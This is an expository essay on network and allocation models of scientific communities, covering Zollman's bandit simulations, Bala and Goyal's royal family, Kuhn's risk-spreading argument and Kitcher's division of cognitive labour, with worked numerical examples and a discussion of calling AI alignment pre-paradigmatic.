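# Fragmented research communities as a way of exploring: network models of science and the case of AI alignment

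## How models represent a research community

Philosophers, sociologists and economists who study science as a collective activity ask how a field should divide its work and who should hear of whose results. The usual view is that a field does badly when it splits into groups that ignore one another, because each group starts from its own foundations, few people build on anyone else's findings, and knowledge fails to accumulate. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave a well-known example, the study of light before Newton, in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book. One school thought light was particles that bodies give off, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others thought the eye itself sent something out. Each author felt forced to build the subject anew, and wrote as much against the other schools as about light. Kuhn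 thought these people were scientists but that their work added up to "something less than science".

In some simulations, under certain conditions, a research community is more likely to settle on the true theory when its members see fewer of each other's results. Misleading results then reach only part of the community, so some members are still testing the better theory when more accurate results come in.

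### Three things that people call fragmentation

A research community can be called fragmented because its members have few communication links, pursue different theories, or use different concepts or standards of success. These often occur together, but any can occur alone. An invented field might consist of six laboratories that study a wilting disease in olive trees. The cause may be a bacterium, in which case a spray should cure the disease, or a lack of some mineral in the soil, in which case a fertiliser should.

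Suppose all six laboratories test the spray and count the trees still alive after a year, but three publish only in Greek and three only in Spanish, and nobody reads both languages. This field is divided only because it has few links. In a second case, all six post every result to a common database and count living trees, but three work on the spray and three on the fertiliser. They see the same results but hold different theories. In a third case, all six read the database and test the spray, but half count living trees and half check whether the bacterium has gone from the sap. If the trees in one trial live and the bacterium stays, half the laboratories record a success and half a failure. Sharing more data will not settle the disagreement, since they already have the same data.

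Real fields are usually fragmented in some ways but not others. According to Kuhn, most people who experimented with electricity in the early eighteenth century read each other's work, yet there were almost as many views of what electricity was as there were important experimenters. They also disagreed about which effects were fundamental. One group chose attraction and the generation of charge by friction, and put off studying conduction for as long as possible, while another started from conduction. So the field had many links between researchers, many theories, and at least some difference in standards.

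### Agents, links and the problem to solve

A network model of science is a simulation that represents researchers as points and the communication links between them as lines. It is a type of agent-based model, in which a programmer gives each simulated individual, or agent, some simple rules and observes what the group does. An agent may represent one scientist or a whole laboratory. A link between two agents means that each sees the other's results.

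The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) illustrates three networks that recur in these models. In a cycle, agents form a ring and each is linked only to its two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with an extra agent at the hub who is linked to everyone. In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other. A network's density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten researchers make 45 pairs, so a complete network of ten has a density of 1, while a cycle of ten has ten links and a density of about 0.22. Members of a department who all attend the same weekly seminar form a denser network than scholars who each write to two correspondents.

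In many models, the agents face a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler has several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. A doctor with two drugs for the same disease faces the same problem if she can learn how well each works only by giving it to patients. She exploits when she prescribes the drug that looks better so far, and explores when she prescribes the other to find out whether it is better, at the risk of giving some patients a worse treatment. The problem is harder when the drugs' success rates are closer, because chance can more easily make the worse drug look better.

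In the standard models, each agent always works on the option it currently believes is best, which modellers call myopic behaviour. Agents do not explore on purpose, so a rival theory gets tested only as long as some agent believes it is best.

Other models replace the handful of options with a map. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) define an epistemic landscape as a map of one research topic, about as broad as the subject of a specialised conference; one of their examples is how young children engage in pretend play. Each point on the map is an approach, meaning a combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Its height is the significance of the truths that the approach would yield. Scientists start without seeing the map and learn the height of a point by going there or by watching someone who has.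 The simplest agent in the simulation takes a step and carries on if the ground has risen. If it has fallen, the agent goes back and picks a new direction at random. This works well on a single smooth hill. On rugged ground with many hills, the agent can get stuck on a low one because every step from the top leads down, as when a laboratory keeps refining a mediocre vaccine and never tries another kind.

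### How evidence changes a belief

In the bandit models a belief is a probability, a number between 0 and 1. A researcher who puts 0.66 on "the new treatment is better" thinks this about twice as likely as not. Bayes' rule fixes how the number should change when evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 makes odds of 3, or three to one. The rule is then a single multiplication:

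odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007), the paper that brought these network models into philosophy, illustrates the rule with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who compare a new treatment with a familiar one. They initially assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment being better, so A and B keep using the old one while C and D try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to come out slightly against it. Each result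 had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so its likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

D's starting odds are 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Her own bad result lowers them to 1.94 × 2/3 = 1.29, a probability of about 0.564, so she still prefers the new treatment. (Zollman prints 0.5621, which looks like a slip.) If she also learns of C's bad result, her odds fall by the same factor to 0.86, a probability of 0.463, and she prefers the old treatment. The same two results lower the probabilities for A, B and C to about 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. If everyone hears all the results, nobody uses the new treatment any more. Everyone already understands the old treatment well, and using it gives no information about the new one, so the four cannot discover their mistake.

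Zollman's simulated researchers are simple Bayesians. They update on a colleague's results but infer nothing from her choice of experiment, although that choice is a clue to what she has heard from others.

The example also assumes that all four researchers assign the same probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, to each result. A fifth researcher might think that the trials measured the wrong thing, and that their outcome was equally likely whichever treatment is better. Her likelihood ratio would be 1, so she could read every paper in the field without changing her mind. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, different standards of success appear as different likelihood ratios, and the early models leave them out. Zollman stipulates that the researchers agree on the probabilities. Weisberg and Muldoon require scientists on the same topic to judge significance alike, or nearly so, and admit that this is an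 idealisation in most real cases. The models therefore apply most directly to fragmentation that consists of few links or different theories. How far their results carry over to a field whose groups disagree about what counts as success is a separate question.

### Convergence, reliability and transient diversity

A community converges when its members settle on one option, as the olive laboratories would if all six ended up using the spray. Zollman stops a simulation run in either of two cases. In the first, every agent has switched to the old treatment, so no new information can arrive. In the second, every agent assigns a probability above 0.9999 to the new treatment being better. A reversal is then still possible, but so unlikely that he ignores it.

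Reliability is the share of simulated communities that end with the correct belief. Zollman makes the new treatment the better one, gives the agents random starting beliefs, and runs each network 10,000 times. If 8,500 of those runs ended with the new treatment, the network's reliability would be 0.85. He warns against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they change with the payoffs he chooses for the two treatments. He cares about which of two networks does better on the same problem, and the "Zollman effect" is the gain in reliability of a sparse network over a dense one. He also records speed, the average number of rounds that the successful communities need.

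Before a community converges, its members may work on different theories for a time, which philosophers call transient diversity. If three olive laboratories use the spray and three the fertiliser for ten years, and then all six take up the spray, the ten years are the period of transient diversity. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) describes it as a period with enough exploration to test many plausible theories. Having few links between researchers is one way to produce it. In the models, stubborn researchers, who are slow to give up a favourite theory, also prolong it, as do researchers who pay more attention to evidence that fits what they already believe.

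### Paradigms, and why people call AI alignment pre-paradigmatic

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. People in and around the field often call it "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn uses "paradigm" to mean a scientific achievement that everyone in a field recognises and that for a time gives the community model problems and solutions. Newton's *Opticks* was one for eighteenth-century physicists. Students learn their trade from such examples, so they seldom argue about fundamentals afterwards and can spend their effort on detailed puzzles, work that Kuhn called normal science. Before its first paradigm, a field has only competing schools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, even progress within one school is difficult at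 that stage, because so much effort goes into arguing with the others over fundamentals.

Calling alignment pre-paradigmatic places it at this early stage. Some of its researchers change how today's language models are trained, some try to work out what goes on inside them, and some develop mathematical theories of idealised agents. Each group has its own framework, a set of concepts, assumptions and methods that defines the problem and what would count as progress on it, and no achievement so far has persuaded all the groups to model their work on it. The label therefore describes the groups' theories and standards, not how much they read each other's work. It also suggests that a paradigm is coming, though Kuhn gives little reason to assume so. He thought the road to a firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous" and left open whether parts of social science had reached one. He also conceded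 that his distinction between the pre-paradigm and paradigm periods was much too schematic, since each early school has something much like a paradigm of its own.

### The positions in the dispute

Zollman argues that fewer links can make a community more reliable. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reply that this benefit is not robust to changes in the models' parameters.

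Other models focus more on how researchers divide among approaches than on who talks to whom. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens argue that a field should spread its researchers across rival approaches, and that competition for credit may produce this spread even among people who agree on which approach is most promising.

Pluralists go further and would have a field keep several systems of thought for good, rather than until one of them wins.

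There is also a case for groups that work mostly separately and occasionally exchange ideas. In biology, Sewall Wright had already pointed out that populations benefit when their subgroups are partly isolated, because a variety of adaptations survives.

An older objection to all of these is that fragmentation mainly slows research. Even Wu and O'Connor, who think a period of diversity is crucial, grant that it has drawbacks. Doctors who keep exploring a bad theory harm their patients, and researchers lack the time and money to explore several options indefinitely.

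## The case that fewer links make a community more reliable

In Zollman's example of four medical researchers, everyone hears about two unlucky trials, C's and D's, so all four then use the old treatment and the community loses the better one. Each trial had a 0.4 chance of going badly even though the new treatment is better, so both go badly in 16 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.4).

If D had heard only of her own trial, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and tried again. If every later trial has the same two possible outcomes, a good result multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a bad one multiplies them by two thirds, so one of each cancels out. Her odds after the first bad trial are 1.29, and one more bad result would lower them to 0.86. She therefore keeps trying as long as her later bad results never outnumber her later good ones.

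Let r be the probability that the bad results ever pull ahead. The next trial is bad with probability 0.4, which puts them ahead immediately. It is good with probability 0.6, and D's tally must then fall by a net two, which has probability r². So r = 0.4 + 0.6r², which gives r = 2/3. (The other solution, r = 1, does not apply because good results are more common.) D therefore has a one-in-three chance of never giving up. If the other three keep reading her reports, C returns to the new treatment once D's later good results outnumber the bad ones by two, B when the lead is three, and A when it is four. If everyone hears every result, the chance of recovery is zero.

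Zollman draws no general lesson from four people and two trials. For that he uses a model from economics.

### The model

In *Learning from Neighbors*, Bala and Goyal (1996) model how people choose between options when they learn from both their own experience and that of others. One application is to farmers learning how productive a new crop is. In its simplest form, the model has two actions and two possible states of the world. The old action succeeds half the time in both states. The new action succeeds with probability π > 1/2 in the state where it is better, and 1 − π in the state where it is worse. Agents know these probabilities but not which state they are in.

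In each round every agent chooses the action that looks better to her. That is the new one if she gives the good state a probability above one half, and the old one if she gives it less. She sees how her own action turned out and how her neighbours' actions turned out, and updates by Bayes' rule. A success with the new action multiplies her odds on the good state by π/(1 − π), and a failure divides them by the same number. If she has so far seen S successes and F failures of the new action, then

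odds now = starting odds × (π/(1 − π))^(S − F)

so only the difference between successes and failures matters. Results from the old action multiply the odds by 1, since they are equally likely in both states. That is the formal meaning of calling the old action uninformative.

In this model, a link therefore only adds a neighbour's successes and failures to an agent's count. In Zollman's example, π = 0.6, so the factor is 1.5.

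Zollman keeps this model and adds his two stopping rules, one of which is much easier to trigger than the other. With π = 0.6, an agent who starts at even odds needs 23 more successes than failures for her credence to pass 0.9999, but a single failure is enough to make her drop the new action. A good new theory is therefore most at risk early on.

Bala and Goyal also prove that in a connected society, where a chain of neighbours joins any two agents, all members get the same expected payoff in the long run. They therefore cannot stay divided for good between a better action and a worse one. Since the community ends up right or wrong as a whole, it makes sense to ask how often it ends up right.

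### The royal family

Any finite society can fail, because everyone might have a long run of bad luck at the same time. Bala and Goyal therefore asked whether an infinitely large society could also fail, and found that it depends on the links between its members.

In one example, agents stand in an endless line and each sees the results of the person on either side. Everyone also sees the results of five of them, the "royal family". The new action is the better one and succeeds with probability π = 0.6. Everyone starts out mildly favouring it, with a probability above 0.5 but below about 0.69, so infinitely many people try it in the first round. There is about a 1 per cent chance (0.4⁵) that all five royals fail. If they do, every agent sees those five failures and at most three successes, her own and her two neighbours'. Failures outnumber successes by at least two, which divides her odds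 that the new action is better by at least 1.5², or 2.25. Her odds started below 2.25 (a probability of about 0.69), so they are now below 1. Everyone therefore abandons the better action in the second round, even though infinitely many people had just succeeded with it.

Without the royal family the chance of failure is zero. The proof uses the same random walk as D's story. If an agent keeps trying the new action, the probability that her failures never outnumber her successes is one third. The probability that this holds for her and both her neighbours is 1/27, and in that case she never sees evidence that would make her stop. Agents three places apart on the line have no neighbours in common, so their results are independent. Among n such agents, the chance that none is in this position is at most (26/27)ⁿ, which is about 2 per cent for a hundred agents and negligible for a thousand.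 One agent who never gives up is enough, because everyone in a connected society ends up with the same payoff.

Bala and Goyal call agents "locally independent" if their neighbourhoods do not overlap. No two agents are locally independent when there is a royal family, because everyone watches the same five people. In simulations of a finite ring without royals, the probability of failure fell roughly exponentially with the size of the ring, which is consistent with the argument.

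The royals can stop a society from learning the truth because everyone starts with similar, mild opinions. If initial opinions vary so widely that some agent is arbitrarily close to certain of the true state, the society can learn the truth despite its royals, because that agent is confident enough to ignore them. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) describe a similar royal family that can prevent learning even among strategic agents, who take account of how others will behave.

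Having few links can also preserve diversity between equally good options. Bala and Goyal take two groups that start out favouring different actions, both of which succeed with probability π. Agents see the results of everyone in their own group. If they also see everyone in the other group, the society is certain to settle on one action. If a single link joins the groups, both actions can survive permanently, though only the two linked agents ever learn that both work. Groups of seven are large enough for this when π = 0.6. Each linked agent sees seven trials of her own group's action in each round and only one of the other group's, so favourable evidence for her own accumulates faster.

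### Zollman's simulations

Real scientific communities are finite, so Zollman used simulations to test finite communities. He also used them to separate two effects of a royal family, which adds links and makes some agents far more visible than others. The hub of the wheel is a royal family of one, while in the cycle and the complete network all agents are equally visible.

He simulated communities of up to about a dozen members, 10,000 times each. The cycle was more reliable than the wheel at every size, and both were more reliable than the complete network. The complete network has no hub and still did worst, so having a highly visible hub cannot be the main problem. Complete networks were faster, however.

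Three networks are a small and rather extreme sample, so Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six members. Among networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common statistic, and sparser networks did better. The only other statistic that noticeably improved the prediction was the clustering coefficient, which measures how far an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. Less clustering went with more success, which fits the idea of local independence, because two colleagues who read each other's work give an agent less independent information than two who do not. How unequally the links were distributed did not correlate with success.

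Four of the five most reliable six-agent networks had the fewest links a connected network can have, so cutting any link would have split the community in two. He recommends limiting information "without making the network disconnected", since agents with no path between them cannot pass on a discovery.

The gain is modest. Success rates for the networks of six all lie between about 0.8 and 0.9, so the best arrangement beats the worst by ten percentage points or less. These figures cover only cases where the new treatment is better. When the old one is better, every network ends up with it, because whoever uses the new treatment keeps getting poor results. If new ideas were better half the time, the overall gain would be half as large.

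It is less clear how general the result is. In 2007 Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same for any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues later disputed this. In a handbook survey, Zollman (2025) himself calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex".

### Why a sparse network holds on to the better theory

Zollman compared the complete network of six scientists with the most reliable network of that size to find out what protects sparse networks. He found that the sparse one has more of what he calls inertia, which shows up in two places.

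One reason fewer links can make a community more reliable is that a round of bad results reaches fewer agents. When agents using the new treatment get worse results than they should expect, everyone in the complete network sees those results, but only a few agents in the sparse network do, so about four times as many agents change treatment in the complete network.

The other appears when a single agent is still using the new treatment. The complete network is then almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. Only one new result arrives in either network, so the size of the audience cannot explain the difference. Zollman attributes it to the strength of the agents' beliefs. Agents in the complete network have probabilities closer to one half, so a single bad result can make them abandon the treatment. This is probably because the last supporter in a complete network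 has already seen every result that drove the others away, while the last supporter in a chain of six may never have heard of most of those failures.

The same barrier holds back good news, which is why sparse networks are slow. Zollman argues that the two delays have different consequences. A community can still hear good news about the better theory later, but once bad news has reached everybody and the last user has stopped, no more evidence about the theory will come.

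### Stubborn researchers

The 2007 model assumes that the old treatment is well understood and that the new one has only two possible success rates. Zollman admitted that these assumptions were "less innocuous" than the rest, and in 2010 he published a version without them. In that version, both options have unknown success rates anywhere between 0 and 1, and agents learn about either option by using it. He introduced it with the history of peptic ulcer research, in which one influential study led most researchers to drop the correct theory.

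A single number captures each agent's belief in the 2007 model, which made it convenient for later work on how scientists' opinions drift apart, such as *Scientific Polarization* (2017). It is not enough here. Two researchers may both expect a drug to work half the time, one because she has seen four patients and the other because she has seen four thousand, and they should react differently to the next result. The 2010 model therefore represents a belief as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates with two parameters, α and β. These behave roughly like counts of remembered successes and failures. The success rate that an agent expects is α/(α + β), and after s successes in n new trials it becomes

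(α + s) / (α + β + n)

An agent can still get stuck. If she begins with α = 1 and β = 3 for the first option, and α = 3 and β = 1 for the second, she expects success rates of 0.25 and 0.75, so she uses the second. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.75, the second option does about as well as she expected, and she probably never tries the first.

In the simulations the true success rates are 0.5 and 0.499, and each experiment consists of 1,000 trials. This makes the problem very hard, because chance alone typically moves an experiment's result by about 0.016 in either direction, about sixteen times the real difference between the options. Later models, such as the one in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), set the two rates at 0.5 and 0.5 + ε, so a smaller ε means a harder problem. Zollman drew the starting values of α and β at random between 0 and 4, low enough for one experiment to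 outweigh them, and checked after 10,000 rounds whether every agent was using the better option. The cycle again did best, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Across all networks of up to six members, the denser ones did worse on average. So having fewer links can help even when both options yield information.

He then made the agents stubborn by giving them larger starting values of α and β. An agent who starts at α = β = 4 and sees 8 successes in 12 trials raises her estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. One who starts at α = β = 50 raises it only to 0.52. If misleading early results do harm by persuading everyone too quickly, agents who are hard to persuade should be safer, and limited dogmatism should protect the community as having fewer links does.

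Limiting links and raising agents' starting values each helped, but the two remedies did not combine well. Zollman ran a cycle, a wheel and a complete network of seven agents each, and gradually raised the maximum starting value from 4 into the thousands. Little changed up to about 1,000. At around 3,000 the three networks performed almost equally, slightly below the best that either approach achieved alone. Beyond that the ranking reversed, and the complete network was by far the best.

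Stubbornness improved the complete network because its members had been learning too fast, and stubborn agents learn more slowly. The cycle got worse because each member sees only three experiments a round, her own and two others, which is too little to overcome a strong prejudice in the time available. Many of these communities had not agreed on either option after 10,000 rounds, and Zollman counted that as failure. He inferred that sparse links and stubborn members together preserve diversity indefinitely, though he observed this only for 10,000 rounds. He concluded that diversity is valuable only for a time, to keep a community from dropping a theory too early.

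The practical advice therefore depends on how readily researchers in a field change their minds. If they do so easily, they may do better with fewer links. If they are already attached to rival theories and slow to give them up, cutting the links between them removes evidence that might eventually persuade them, and in the model they do better with more communication.

### Which assumptions do the work

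The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that a theory stops producing evidence once people stop working on it. Doctors, for example, cannot learn how well a drug works if nobody prescribes it. But astronomers who disagree about what makes a certain kind of star explode can all watch the same explosions whichever theory they favour, so they keep seeing evidence against a mistaken consensus. Zollman grants that scientists who were passive observers would not get stuck on the wrong theory. The second assumption is that experiments on the old theory are not informative about the new one. If either assumption is false, hearing of more results does none of the harm described here.

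Where a field falls between these cases is partly a matter of judgement. Zollman thinks the model fits a good deal of science. He cites the philosopher Larry Laudan, who held that scientists choose the theory they expect to solve the most problems. Scientists usually know the established theory's record well but cannot judge a new one without trying it, so their choice resembles the one between the old and the new treatment.

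The 2010 model also gives each theory a fixed success rate, regardless of how long people have worked on it. Zollman concedes that real theories' success rates may change, since one success can open up new applications and a theory can run out of good ones. A theory that starts badly but improves with effort would look worse at first than it deserves, and would presumably need more protection than the model suggests. The simulations cannot test this because their theories do not improve.

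The other assumption is that agents always work on whatever looks best at the moment. If each doctor in a complete network gave the less promising treatment to one patient in twenty, evidence about it would keep coming in, and the community could correct its mistake without restricting who sees the results. Bala and Goyal rule this out partly to keep the mathematics manageable. Zollman's reasons are closer to scientific practice. Tenure, grants and prizes reward present success, so researchers have little reason to spend years on a theory they doubt. They would also rather leave that work to colleagues, because they can learn as much from a colleague's experiment as from their own without having to do the work, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody tests the doubtful theory.

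Kitcher and Strevens rely on competition for credit to keep some researchers working on a theory those researchers think is probably wrong. Zollman objects that such people act against their own best judgement about which theory is true. The agents in his model work on the theory they believe in. They disagree because they start with different beliefs, and with few links between them, shared results don't erase those differences too soon.

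## The case for spreading researchers over rival theories

The agents in Zollman's models keep working on different theories because some of them have not seen the results that count against a theory. Kuhn thought that scientists who have read the same papers can still reasonably choose different theories, and that a field needs some of them to do so.

### Kuhn on spreading the risk

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five things scientists want from a theory. It should be accurate, so that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, internally and with accepted theories about related matters. It should have broad scope and explain much more than the facts it was designed for. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected, and fruitful, leading to new discoveries.

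Kuhn thinks these criteria give scientists a shared basis for choosing between theories but do not settle the choice, because each is imprecise and they often conflict. Consistency counted against Copernicus, since the accepted explanations of why stones fall and how water pumps work required the earth to stand still. Simplicity counted for him if it meant using fewer circles to explain the general pattern of a planet's motion, because Copernicus needed one and Ptolemy two. But calculating a planet's position at a particular time took about as much work in either system. Accuracy could not decide the matter until Kepler overhauled the Copernican system, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death.

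Two rival theories can also each be more accurate about different things. Some eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, while others thought the materials combine with oxygen. The oxygen theory explained how weights change in chemical reactions, but the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Each chemist had to decide which explanation mattered more. Kuhn thinks such decisions depend partly on a scientist's career, for instance on how much of her own work the new theory would overturn, and partly on ideas from outside science.

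His argument that a community benefits from this disagreement goes roughly like this:

1. The shared criteria do not fix a choice, so competent scientists with the same evidence may choose differently.
2. Most new theories turn out to be wrong, a few turn out to be right, and nobody can reliably tell them apart at the start.
3. People have to work on a new theory for some time before anyone can see how accurate or fruitful it is.
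4. If all scientists followed one precise rule, they would all switch theories at the same moment. With a lenient rule they would drop old theories before anyone had tried to improve them, and with a strict rule nobody would try a new theory at all.
5. Because scientists weigh the criteria differently, some take up the new theory early while others go on improving the old one, so the community has not staked everything on one guess.

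Kuhn sketched the argument in the 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, calls it one of Kuhn's profoundest arguments and regrets that philosophers have neglected it. In 1996, Alexander Rueger asked a related question, how it can be rational for an individual to work on a theory that does not yet meet the standards for a good one. His answer is that choosing a theory involves cognitive risk. Two chemists may agree that a new theory has a one-in-five chance of being right, but one may prefer steady, safe results while the other accepts that four out of five such projects will probably fail for the chance that one changes the field. On this view, neither is mistaken, and their different attitudes to risk are enough to explain why they choose differently.

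It is less clear that people's differences will produce a good division of researchers. If nine chemists in ten happen to be cautious, the new theory gets one chemist in ten, whether its prospects are excellent or poor. We can't tell from Kuhn's argument or from people's attitudes to risk how large the minority should be. That depends on how much a theory or method gains from each extra person who works on it.

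### Kitcher's allocation model

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) starts with an invented story about chemists. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the two figures. If every chemist rationally follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides as soon as it hears the result. Kitcher thinks such a community is badly run, although nobody in it has reasoned badly.

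Scientists can believe one theory and work on another, but Kitcher thinks the same problem then arises about which theory to work on. A scientist who only wants to hold true beliefs herself has reason to work on the better-supported theory as well as believe it, because working on one that is probably false is likely to lead her to more falsehoods. Working on the weaker theory starts to make sense only when she considers what other scientists are doing.

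His model has N researchers who want to know the structure of a molecule, and two methods for finding it. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. The chance that method i finds the answer when n people use it is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. Each extra person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the answer is the sum

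p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n)))

This sum is largest when one more person would add equally to either method, that is, when p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n)). Taking logarithms gives the best number of people for the first method:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If the first method is more promising, the community should still divide as long as ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Dividing is therefore better when there are many researchers, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when their prospects are close.

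Suppose ten researchers can work on two methods, exactly one of which is right, and they all agree that the first is right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If n people work on the right method, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/2). With all ten on the first method, the community succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − e^(−5)) = 0.596. When it fails, it is nearly always because the method was wrong, so more effort could not have helped. With five on each method, five people are certain to be on the right one, and the community succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−2.5) = 0.918.

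Kitcher's formula gives n = 5 + ln 1.5, or about 5.4. Since n must be a whole number, an even split is best, slightly ahead of six and four, which gives a 0.916 chance of success. So the community should divide equally even though all its members think one method is more likely to be right. If all ten worked on the likelier method, moving one to the other would raise the community's chance of success as long as the odds against the other method were below about 90 to 1, although the gain would be tiny near that point.

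A researcher who thinks only about her own chances may still choose the method more likely to work. If she ignores everyone else, her chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−1/2)) = 0.236 with that method and 0.4 × (1 − e^(−1/2)) = 0.157 with the other. If she knows that the other nine researchers are already on the more likely method and wants to be on the team that finds the answer, her chances are 0.596 and 0.157. Yet joining the nine would raise the community's chance of success by less than 0.003, while working alone on the other method would raise it by 0.157, about sixty times as much.

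An even split would not last among people who reason this way. Each member of the team on the less likely method has a 0.367 chance of being on the successful team but would have a 0.570 chance if she switched, and the incentive to switch grows with each person who leaves. The problem would disappear if we defined a rational researcher as someone who does whatever gives the community the best chance of success. Kitcher prefers to call that altruism, because philosophers have usually meant something else by individual rationality.

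The same numbers can be used to test Kuhn's hope that differences in temperament will divide a field. Suppose each of the ten researchers chooses independently, according to how she weighs the criteria, and has the same fixed chance of ending up on the less likely method. If that chance is one half, the community succeeds 89 per cent of the time, close to the best possible. If it is one in twenty, about 60 per cent of such communities have nobody on the less likely method, and the overall success rate is only 67 per cent. If it is 95 per cent, the success rate falls to 50 per cent, worse than if everyone had followed the evidence. So differences of opinion help when they are about evenly balanced, but Kuhn's argument gives no reason to expect that they will be.

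### Credit for being first

Kitcher then imagines chemists in a neighbouring country who do not care about the molecule and only want the prize for finding its structure. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it is equally likely to win, so each of the n people using method i has a pᵢ(n)/n chance of the prize. The more people use a method, the smaller each one's chance of winning if it succeeds.

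In the ten-researcher example, the chances are:

| On the likelier method | On the other | Community succeeds | Each person's chance of the prize, likelier method | Each person's chance of the prize, other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.596 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.751 | 0.066 | 0.157 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.842 | 0.074 | 0.126 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.893 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.916 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
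| 5 | 5 | 0.918 | 0.110 | 0.073 |

When all ten chemists are on the likelier method, each has a 0.060 chance of the prize, and the first to switch would have 0.157. People keep leaving until six remain. With seven on the likelier method, each has a 0.083 chance but would have 0.086 as the fourth person on the other method, so one more leaves. None of the remaining six would gain by becoming the fifth there, so Kitcher calls this kind of distribution stable. The split is roughly proportional to p₁ and p₂, and the community's chance is only 0.002 below the best possible. As a community, selfish chemists do much better than chemists who each follow the evidence.

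Kitcher says this result holds only if the weaker method's prospects are not too small. If the likelier method's probability in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.8, a lone researcher on the other method has a slightly worse chance of the prize than she would have as one of ten on the likelier method, so nobody switches. The community then succeeds with probability 0.795, although a split of six and four would give 0.933. Competition for the prize keeps some researchers on a theory that is nearly as good as its rival, but it leaves a much weaker theory with none, even when the community would do better if some worked on it.

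It can also fail when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher considers a second function for this case, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the method approaches saturation at kN people:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N² for n below kN, and pᵢ from there on

Suppose there are a hundred researchers, the two methods have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 as before, and thirty people are enough to give either method its full chance of success. If all hundred work on the likelier method, each has a 0.006 chance of the prize. Someone who switches alone can do so little that her chance falls to about 0.0013, so everyone stays. If six people switch together, each has a chance of about 0.0069, and others then have reason to follow until about sixty people work on the likelier method and forty on the other. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" is useful, because a laboratory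 director can take her students with her. A few strong groups may therefore be better at opening a new line of research than many independent people.

He gets a similar result for rival theories, which is the case that he started with. Let the two theories be true with probabilities q₁ and q₂, which add up to 1. The community gains u₁ if everyone has worked on the true theory and loses u₁ if everyone has worked on the false one. If people have worked on both, it gains a smaller amount u₂ when one theory overcomes its problems and the other does not, and nothing if the question remains open. Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. Dividing is then better when

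p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

With the probabilities of the 1787 story, 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02u₁, so the chemists should divide unless a true theory has little chance of succeeding or a divided effort is worth very little. At 0.6 and 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.2u₁. The formula assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its problems, which Kitcher calls very optimistic. In this version, people selfishly want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, and this also leads them to divide in proportion to q₁ and q₂, for values that Kitcher specifies.

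Kitcher also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. When they can, it matters whether a prize goes to everyone who gets the answer or only to whoever gets it first. Under science's priority rule, the first to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close behind the others are. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) explains the rule as a way of allocating people among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

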